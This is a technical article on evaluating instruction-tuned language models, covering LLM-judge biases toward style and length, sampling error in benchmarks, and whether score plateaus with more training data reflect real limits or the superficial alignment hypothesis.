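| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

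These losses are relative, so a score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained an important error, and to less than 2 if every answer were sarcastic.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because sarcasm affects the whole answer, while the researchers changed only one fact in each. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed errors that a stronger judge would catch, and few users would want an obnoxious assistant. Still, the errors were serious, such as changing a claim that a condition always holds to a claim that it never does. A score that falls five times as much for brevity as for such an error is hard to defend.

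Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the models' ranking hardly changed. This would be expected if the verdict depends largely on style, because a model's style varies less between subjects than its knowledge does.

### Higher win rate, lower accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices as a judge with an answer key on the same questions. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

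| Test | Measure | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% | – |
| | Judge's choice | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA (multihop questions) | Accuracy | 21% | 36% | – |
| | Judge's choice | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model on all but 15.6% of questions, even though it was right only about a third as often as the task-tuned model (14.7% versus 46.5%). The task-tuned model must have been right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 31.8% of questions (46.5 − 14.7), so the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2% of all questions (31.8 − 15.6). Some of its other choices were between two wrong answers, where preferring the friendlier one is reasonable.

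On the multihop questions, the task-tuned model did better both in the judge's ratings and against the answer key. Raghavendra and colleagues had trained both task-tuned models to answer in the same unusual format, a chain of sub-questions followed by a final answer, so a bias against that format can't fully explain the GSM8K result. Perhaps GPT-4o could recognise a wrong name more easily than a wrong sum, which it would have had to recalculate. It can solve most school maths problems, so prompting it to work out the answer first might well have produced a different result.

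### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues found that their 13B models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Longer answers usually contain more different tokens, so this number partly reflects length. They doubt that GPT-4 judges answers only by token count, and better answers may also be longer.

Two of the datasets help separate length from the quality of the writer. ChatGPT generated the answers in Baize, which average 53 tokens, and the model trained on them had a win rate of 21.9%. People wrote the answers in Open Assistant, which average 213 tokens, and the model trained on those reached 58.1%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but having a chatbot write the answers was not enough to produce a high win rate.

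*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length by changing the prompt given to a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The same model supplied the reference answers, so its win rate with the standard prompt is 50% by definition. The win rate fell to 22.9% when the prompt told the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible.

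Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It begins with a formula for the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. The second term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length has less effect. In the third term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

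Dubois and colleagues estimate these values from the judge's choices, then set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts. Suppose a model has no general advantage, difficulty makes no difference, and the model's long answers give a length term of 0.6. Its predicted win rate is σ(0.6), or about 65%. Without the length term, it is σ(0), or 50%.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the reference answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The corrected ranking also correlated better with the ranking by human votes on Chatbot Arena (0.98 instead of 0.94). That improvement was measured on 38 models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

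The correction removes only part of the effect of length. The corrected win rate of an older version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% across the same three prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved another model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

It also does not adjust for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with elements such as headings and lists. Other pairs set an answer against a padded version almost three times as long. The scores below are the share of choices for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

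| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is large for most of the model judges.

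The preference for length now depends on the judge. If training on more data made a model's answers longer, its scores might rise steadily with Llama 3.3 as the judge but fall slightly with Claude Sonnet 4. However, all five judges favoured length when it was useful, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases.

Presentation can also affect ratings that should not depend on it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests four general-purpose judges on research ideas written up in different styles. Clarity ratings changed most, followed by feasibility ratings.

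### Imitating ChatGPT

A model can learn to write like a good chatbot without becoming much more knowledgeable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

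Their ratings soon stopped improving as training data grew, and GPT-4's ratings were also fairly flat, but larger base models got better ratings. Gudibande and colleagues then measured how closely the tuned models copied ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
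| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The models had learned the tone completely, and much of the rest, by 20 million tokens. If raters respond mainly to these qualities, that may explain why their ratings level off early. One imitation model answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had. Its answer was completely wrong, though ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

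The same training produced little or no gain on tests with answer keys. MMLU and HumanEval scores did not improve over the base models'. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15. Training instead on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs resembling the test raised the scores to 22 and 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

The Natural Questions results probably exaggerate the changes in knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so a conversational reply can fail even when it contains the right fact. The 6,000 examples also taught the model to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests. The MMLU and HumanEval results are better evidence that the models had gained little.

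Wang and colleagues are more favourable to imitation data, arguing that it can bring substantial gains if it covers a wide range of skills. In their experiments, training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT raised its score from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU, from 14.5 to 27.0 on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 34.1 on HumanEval.

Some of the conflict may come from how the two teams tested their base models. Gudibande and colleagues included five solved questions in each MMLU prompt, which shows an untuned model what to do, while Wang and colleagues included none. Part of the gain Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from learning the format. That explanation doesn't work for GSM8K, where they did provide solved examples.

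The first team's training settings may also have hurt its results. It reports a learning rate of 0.002, which is 100 times the rate used by Ivison and colleagues, who follow Wang and colleagues' procedure. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and a very high one can damage the base model's existing knowledge.

In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested other teams' models separately on problem-solving and writing, with ChatGPT judging the writing for relevance and coherence. They found that open models wrote impressively but had much room to improve at problem-solving. Vicuna 13B, a LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT, averaged 39.2 on five problem-solving tests, only one point more than its base model. Flan-T5, a slightly smaller model tuned on the FLAN collection, averaged 50.8, although it solved no HumanEval problems.

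### What people prefer

The best argument for LLM judges is that they usually agree with people. Soumik cites an early finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench more than 80% of the time. In Soumik's own tests, the best combination of judge and instructions agreed with people on 71.0% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons. That judge rated each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and evaluated every pair in both orders. Soumik counts a tie as correct only if the human verdict was also a tie, which makes agreement harder.

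Judges do better at ranking whole models, where errors on individual prompts can cancel out. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with correct answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. The human votes had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but chat metrics seem to track human preferences better than they track correct answers.

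Human preferences also depend on style. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the formula that turns votes into ratings. This adjustment is similar to the length correction for AlpacaEval. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect.

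They treat style as more than an error in the votes, since people care how an assistant expresses itself. They imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, detailed, well-formatted ones. Which is better depends on what the user needs. Someone drafting a letter has good reason to prefer the model that writes better, but a wrong answer to a sum is useless however well the model presents it.

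Correcting for style can also go too far. Explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and often better, and a statistical correction may remove some of the credit for the improvement along with the effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Meanwhile, the practice has spread. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later post from LMArena, adds emojis and emotional tone to the correction, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes style control in another user-preference ranking.

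Human votes are also an imperfect standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested models on Chatbot Arena and published only selected scores, and that unequal access to Arena data lets developers overfit to the Arena. A judge that reproduces the Arena ranking would also reproduce any such distortion.

Results also depend on what raters are asked. Wang and colleagues had 18 researchers and students decide whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it did what the prompt asked without significant errors or repetition. On AlpacaEval, their 7B model trained on the full mixture beat a 65B model trained only on human-made data, by 48.6% to 43.4%, but the human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. The larger model seems to have made fewer serious mistakes while writing less appealing answers.

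### Judges with a reference answer

An LLM judge can check correctness more reliably if it is given the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual procedure for factual questions, in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Such a judge can accept a correct answer in a long reply, whereas word-overlap scoring would penalise the reply for its length.

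The judge's instructions can also discourage it from favoring style. For questions about legal documents, *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) uses a prompt that makes a verified reference the authority, puts key facts first, and tells the judge not to prefer wordier or more confident answers.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), also on legal questions, a judge given the official answers agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and rejected another 10.8% that people considered correct. People had rated 72% of the answers as correct, so the judge rejected about one correct answer in seven. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official ones.

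*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same strictness. Among 624 answers, judges with references made 5 errors by being too lenient and 66 by being too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to human annotators, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that received retrieved facts.

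Without a reference or other evidence, an LLM judge has to rely on its own knowledge to tell whether an answer is correct. JudgeBench tests this ability with pairs of answers that differ in correctness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites JudgeBench along with recent findings that judges can miss edits that should change their verdict, and that judges of citations accept claims the cited passage does not support.

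Reference answers would have helped with the GSM8K comparison, but many chat prompts have none. A request for a poem or a persuasive memo has many possible good answers, so a judge has to rely on its own preferences or on criteria someone wrote for it.

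## How can a real plateau be told from a limit of the test?

Even a judge with no preference for style would miss some improvements, because every test has a limited number of questions. A flat curve can mean that more data didn't help, or that it helped too little for the test to detect. It is often hard to tell which from published scores, because most results on question-and-answer tests are still reported without error bars, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

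### Sampling error

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the similar questions that someone could have asked. Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. When every question is simply right or wrong, or won or lost, the typical size of this variation is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

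Ivison and colleagues tested on 755 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and kept the other 50 as queries for selecting data. A win rate of 50% on 755 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be between 46% and 54%.

A plateau is a claim about the difference between two models, A and B, and that difference has its own standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

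The factor r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If their errors are independent, r is 0 and the difference between two win rates near 50% is uncertain by 2.6 points. If r is 0.5, the uncertainty falls to 1.8 points. Models in a size series share a base model and often much of their data, so they will tend to fail on the same questions. Researchers can only benefit from the smaller uncertainty if they compare the models question by question, because r can't be calculated from two published averages.

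Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models are compared question by question, the error in the difference between their scores is about as large as the error in one model's score. The data all came from tests with correct answers, so this rule of thumb may not apply to win rates.

A real gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% threshold. On 755 prompts, that is about 5 points if the two models are compared prompt by prompt and their scores correlate at r = 0.5, and about 7 points without prompt-by-prompt comparison. An AlpacaEval curve can therefore look flat while the model improves by three or four points. Miller estimates, under plausible assumptions, that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a gap of three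 points reliably.

Coding tests are often much smaller. HumanEval has 164 problems. Wang calculates that, for a model that solves half of them, a difference between two scores must reach 11 points to be significant, or 8 if the scores are compared problem by problem. Averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. In Ivison and colleagues' balanced series, the HumanEval score rose from 28.2 to 32.2. They gave the model several attempts per problem, which reduces the error, but chance could still account for much of that rise.

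### The error of a broad average

The same formula gives a rough standard error for each of the seven tests that Ivison and colleagues averaged. The scores below are for 326,000 balanced random examples.

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 51.5 | 0.42 |
| SQuAD | 10,570 | 87.9 | 0.32 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 45.1 | 0.62 |
| TyDiQA | 5,077 | 50.7 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 21.8 | 1.14 |
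| AlpacaEval | 755 | 43.2 | 1.80 |
| HumanEval | 148 | 32.2 | 3.84 |

If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by seven. That is about 0.6 points, or 0.9 for the difference between two models. HumanEval contributes almost three quarters of the variance, and the average of the other six benchmarks would have a standard error of about 0.4.

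These figures are approximate because the formula overstates the error for some tests and understates it for others. It overstates the error for tests that give partial credit, such as SQuAD and TyDiQA, and for HumanEval, where Ivison and colleagues average over several attempts. It understates the error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. Tripling the standard error for both SQuAD and TyDiQA would raise the error of the seven-test average to only about 0.7.

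The average's standard error is about a third of AlpacaEval's, partly because the average draws on 38,000 questions instead of 755. Suppose more data raised all seven scores by two points. The average would rise by more than twice the standard error of its difference, while AlpacaEval would rise by less than one standard error of its own difference. A reader could wrongly conclude that chat ability had levelled off and the other skills had not.

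The average is less sensitive when only one skill improves. A seven-point gain on AlpacaEval alone is 2.7 times its standard error, but it raises the average by only one point, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Whether sampling error matters depends on the claim. In *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. "More data does not improve chat ability" is a claim about the wider population, so it should be reported with the wider error bars.

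### Training runs and judges

Two training runs on the same data also produce different models, because the random seed changes the order of the examples and sometimes the starting values of some parameters. Adding test questions does not reduce this variation.

Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between seeds on a 1,000-question benchmark was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. But the five Tülu 3 runs with different seeds had averages within 0.3 points of each other, so a broad average and a large training set may keep the variation small.

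Ivison and colleagues ran each random baseline three times, with new data each time, but ran the other settings once. Their averages of 50.9 for 326,000 selected examples and 50.8 for the whole pool are therefore compatible with a modest difference in either direction.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate this variation with less compute. They pretrained 20 models with a billion parameters each, changing either the starting values or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs also fluctuated a lot between the last saved checkpoints of a single run. On one science test, a model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points during its final 30 checkpoints. Using the last checkpoints to estimate variation between runs may work less well for instruction tuning, where training is short and the learning rate usually falls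 to nearly zero at the end, which would make those checkpoints very similar.

When an LLM scores the answers, the choice of judge is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate the safety of 141 answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness produced 44% of the variance in the final score, and their disagreements about particular answers produced another 17%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Rating more answers would not have reduced the error from differences in strictness.

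A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts the scores at all dataset sizes up or down without changing the shape of the curve. The shape changes only if the judge's preferences concern something that varies with dataset size, for example answer length when models trained on more data give longer answers. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison with a second judge. When Kaur and colleagues did so, the two judges' scores peaked at different dataset sizes.

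### Evidence that nothing changed

Failing to find a significant gain is weak evidence of a plateau. Kaur and colleagues' Mistral-7B scored 38.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with 1,000 training examples and 36.7 with 4,000. With 805 prompts and independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3. This rules out the 15-point gain that LLaMA-3-8B made over the same range, but not a small improvement.

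An equivalence test is the standard way to support a claim of no change. Before the experiment, researchers set the smallest gain that would matter, and they claim a plateau only if the whole confidence interval lies below that gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines this kind of threshold with two checks on the test itself. One compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and the other uses a change known to have an effect.

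An equivalence test needs about 2,400 prompts to show that a win rate near 50% has changed by less than two points, even if the observed change is exactly zero. This estimate uses Wang's rule of thumb and a 95% interval. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard all have far fewer prompts.

### Ceilings in win rates

A win rate can also flatten because the reference model is too weak. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to analyse comparisons, gives each model a quality score s:

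P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores. If more data raises a model's s by 0.2, a win rate of 50% rises to 55.0%, but a win rate of 90% rises only to 91.7%. Sampling error is also smaller near 90%, but it shrinks less than the gain does, so detecting the same improvement there takes about 2.8 times as many prompts.

In this example with invented numbers, s rises by 0.4 with each fourfold increase in data. The three references differ only in strength.

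| Examples | Win rate against a weak reference | Against a similar one | Against a very strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.1 | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 91.7 | 45.0 | 2.7 |
| 16,000 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 3.9 |
| 64,000 | 96.1 | 64.6 | 5.7 |

In the first column, the gains shrink from 3.6 to 2.6 to 1.8 points, which looks like a plateau. Against the similar reference, each of the same four models scores nearly 10 points higher than the one before it. A very strong reference compresses the scores again, this time near zero.

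AlpacaEval has had both problems. The original version compares models with Davinci-003, which many later models beat easily. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo instead, but *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) gives it little weight because the win rates of the paper's models were too close together.

Converting win rates to the Bradley-Terry scale can change how two gains compare. When Ivison and colleagues selected data with Arena-Hard prompts, AlpacaEval rose from 45.6 to 59.4 in the Tülu 2 pool and from 80.2 to 84.5 in the Tülu 3 pool. The second gain is less than a third of the first in percentage points, but a little over half of it on the Bradley-Terry scale (0.30 against 0.56).

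*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 reference models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Mid-strength references gave rankings closest to those from comparing every pair of models directly. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst reference because it beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not show how the others ranked.

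They also calculated how many prompts it takes to separate two close models when one does better on 55% of the prompts that distinguish them. With o3 as the reference, it takes 1,372 prompts, almost twice as many as the benchmark contains. They recommend comparing models directly with each other when there are only two or three. Direct comparison suits a size series well, since the judge can compare the model trained on more data with the one trained on less, and the two are usually close in quality.

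The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number describes each model's quality. Real judgements don't always fit this assumption. For example, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A second reference model is therefore a better check than a conversion formula.

Tests with answer keys also have ceilings, because scores cannot exceed 100% and some keys contain mistakes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studies 60 benchmarks and calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. Saturation in this sense is a property of the benchmark, whereas a plateau in scores as the training set grows could come from the data, the model or the benchmark.

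### Faults in size series

With only two or three dataset sizes, chance can easily produce a flat step. Suppose a win rate really rises by 1.3 points with each doubling of the data, and researchers test six sizes, each twice the last, on 755 prompts. Each step is only half its standard error, so any of them could look flat or even negative. A straight line fitted through all six results would have a slope about three times its standard error, which is good evidence of a rise.

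Testing every pair of sizes separately creates the opposite risk. Six models make 15 pairs, and at a 5% threshold there is a fair chance that at least one pair will differ significantly by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore analyses all the language models in a single statistical model that accounts for shared questions and the number of comparisons.

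The choice of horizontal axis can also make a steady trend look like a plateau. Suppose a score rises by two points with every doubling of the data, from 40 at 1,000 examples to 52 at 64,000. On an ordinary axis, the last doubling takes up half the width, so the curve seems to shoot up and then flatten. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, so the trend is a straight line. The ordinary axis is still useful for showing how much data each gain required, since the first two points took 1,000 more examples and the last two took 32,000.

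Training for the same number of epochs at every dataset size usually makes extra data look more useful than it is. In Ivison and colleagues' series, the model gets about 156 updates from 10,000 examples and about 39,000 from 2.5 million. The extra updates may explain some of the gain. If the number of updates is fixed instead, the model sees a small dataset many times and may overfit. A fairer comparison would use the best number of epochs for each size.

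Extra data also looks less useful than it is when a study adds the best examples first or draws them all from one kind of source, as in the experiment behind LIMA's plateau. A similar problem arises when a dataset grows mainly through new answers to old questions.

### Faults in averages

An average gives most influence to the tests whose scores vary most between models. It can also hide opposite changes, as in this example with invented numbers:

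| Test | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test 1 | 30 | 36 |
| Mathematics test 2 | 32 | 38 |
| Reading | 70 | 65 |
| Chat win rate | 45 | 38 |
| Average of all four | 44.25 | 44.25 |
| Average without mathematics test 2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| Average without chat | 44.0 | 46.3 |

Every score has changed, even though the average of all four suggests saturation. The two mathematics tests measure nearly the same skill, so the average counts mathematics twice. With only one of them included, the average falls by two points, and without the chat metric it rises by more than two.

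An apparent fall in one skill needs an error bar too. In Ivison and colleagues' unbalanced series, the SQuAD score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 while the average rose. By the simple formula, this fall is four times its standard error. But SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and if that tripled the standard error, as it did for DROP, the fall would be only 1.3 times its standard error.

Weighting tests by their number of questions, as Feuer and colleagues do in SOS-Bench, reduces the average's sampling error. For the seven tests above, the error would fall from about 0.6 to 0.2 points. But MMLU would get 37% of the weight and HumanEval 0.4%, so a large gain in coding would barely change the average.

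Adding tests does not always help either. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within a training run, so a higher ratio means a test separates models better. For base models with a billion parameters, the ratio was 10.0 for an average of 30 tests, 9.8 for MMLU alone and 27.9 for the factual test TriviaQA. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Averaging reduces noise, but if different models do well on different tests, it also brings their scores closer together.

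Training data chosen to suit a set of tests can raise the average score on them without improving the model as much on other tasks. When Ivison and colleagues selected data using WildChat conversations instead of sample questions from their seven tests, the GSM8K score fell from 35.2 to 24.8, which accounts for about half of the drop in the average. But the score was 36.2 when they used queries from Arena-Hard, which contains mathematics, so the benefit seems to come from including mathematics in the queries rather than from matching GSM8K itself. The best way to guard against this inflated average is to use a test that played no part in choosing the data.

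### A checklist for a claimed plateau

1. Multiply the standard error of the difference by 2.8. If the result is larger than a gain worth having, the flat curve says little.
2. Look for repeated training runs at each size. With one run each, treat differences of a point or two as unresolved.
3. If a win rate levels off above about 85% or below about 10%, look for a comparison with a closer reference model, or between the trained models themselves.
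4. Redraw the curve on a logarithmic axis and judge the trend over all the sizes, not the last step.
5. Work out how many updates each model received, and whether anyone trained the small set for longer.
6. Find out how the researchers chose the added examples. A random sample from a varied pool is better evidence than a ranked list or a single source.
7. For an average, read the separate scores, count how many tests cover each skill, and check whether the training data were designed for them.
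8. Prefer results that hold with a second judge, or on a test that the researchers did not use to choose the data.

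## Does a fast plateau mean that the base model could already do it?

When a score really does level off after a thousand examples, sometimes the base model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to answer. LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known version of this idea. But how quickly the score levels off isn't enough to tell, because a model can also learn something new from very few examples, and it can need thousands before it dependably uses an ability it already has.

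### The hypothesis and its parts

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the style of an exam paper, a forum or a help page, and on this view tuning mainly makes it use the help-page style. They inferred that "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a model.

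This combines claims about where abilities come from, what tuning teaches and how many examples it takes. Raghavendra and colleagues set out to test all three, but they restated two of them more strongly. In the original, a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, and a few examples can tune it "sufficiently". They dropped the "almost" and wrote that a few examples can saturate the model's performance on a task. A model that is good after 1,000 examples and better after 100,000 contradicts the restatement but not necessarily the original.

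The claim about the number of examples also doesn't follow from the claim about pretraining. Suppose a base model can carry out every kind of step in school arithmetic but gets each step right only 90% of the time. It will solve 43% of eight-step problems (0.9⁸). If tuning raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will solve 85%. Its score nearly doubles without it learning any new kind of step, and that improvement could easily take thousands of examples.

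Breadth can have the same effect. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider a task made up of n concepts, where each training example covers one concept at random. Seeing every concept at least once takes on average

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples. That is about 519 for 100 concepts and about 7,485 for 1,000. Donoway and colleagues use this to model skills that are new to the model, but the arithmetic is the same if the model already has 1,000 abilities and needs one example to bring out each of them.

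### What improves after the first 100 examples

In Raghavendra and colleagues' power-law curves, scores on single skills keep rising with more data. To find out what was improving, they examined the mistakes made on school mathematics and multihop questions by the base Llama-3-8B and by versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and a full training set. The training answers all followed the same chain of sub-questions, with a separator before the final answer.

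GPT-4o labelled every wrong answer. It checked separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors, so one answer could have several labels. Format errors largely disappeared after 100 examples in both tasks. Reasoning errors, and calculation errors in mathematics, kept falling with more data.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the number of reasoning errors correlated more closely with the total number of mistakes (r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for multihop questions) than the number of format errors did (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations add little evidence, because each covers only four levels of training and GPT-4o labelled only wrong answers, so once the format is right, nearly every remaining mistake has to count as reasoning or calculation. It is more informative that format errors disappeared early, because this means that learning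 the format can't explain the later gains.

GPT-4o's labels may be unreliable, since it often preferred wrong answers to right ones when it judged answers to the same mathematics test. But labelling is easier than judging, because GPT-4o was told that each answer was wrong and only had to identify the error. It may have confused arithmetic errors with reasoning errors, but a missing separator or sub-question is hard to overlook. Comparing its labels with human labels for a sample of the answers would show how reliable they are.

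Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the models improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. In the eight-step example above, either change would produce the same fall in reasoning errors.

### Teaching a model 100 new facts

Facts are easier to trace than reasoning skills, because a model can't have learned in pretraining about events that happened after it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3-8B, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. One direct question was which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the matching multihop question was who that artist's father is.

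Models got the new facts either from tuning on the direct questions and their answers or from a prompt containing the relevant event. Some of the models had first been trained on older multihop questions, which contained none of the new facts. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Earlier training | How the model got the new facts | Direct questions | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
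| None (base model) | Not at all | 8 | 12 |
| Multihop questions | Not at all | 32 | 27 |
| None (base model) | Tuning | 65 | 37 |
| Multihop questions | Tuning | 81 | 55 |
| None (base model) | Prompt | 49 | 34 |
| LIMA | Prompt | 58 | 48 |
| Multihop questions | Prompt | 86 | 71 |

After tuning on the facts, the direct questions mostly test memory, because they were also the training prompts. The multihop questions are a better test, and the base model's score on them rose from 12 to 37. So a hundred examples can teach a model something it did not get from pretraining, which is the clearest reason not to treat improvement from a few examples as proof that the ability was already there.

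A hundred facts add very little to what a model learns in pretraining, so this test is consistent with "almost entirely" but not with "entirely."

The second row is odd because multihop training raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 without supplying any of the facts. Perhaps some of the answers were guessable, or the cutoff was less sharp than the researchers assumed, and the base model answered too poorly for its score to reflect what it had learned. So even for facts, a low score before tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer.

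When the event was in the prompt, every model had the same information, but the multihop scores ranged from 34 to 71. Tuning on LIMA's chat data produced part of that difference, and practice at multihop questions produced considerably more. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the gap between 48 and 71 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The case that tuning adds no knowledge

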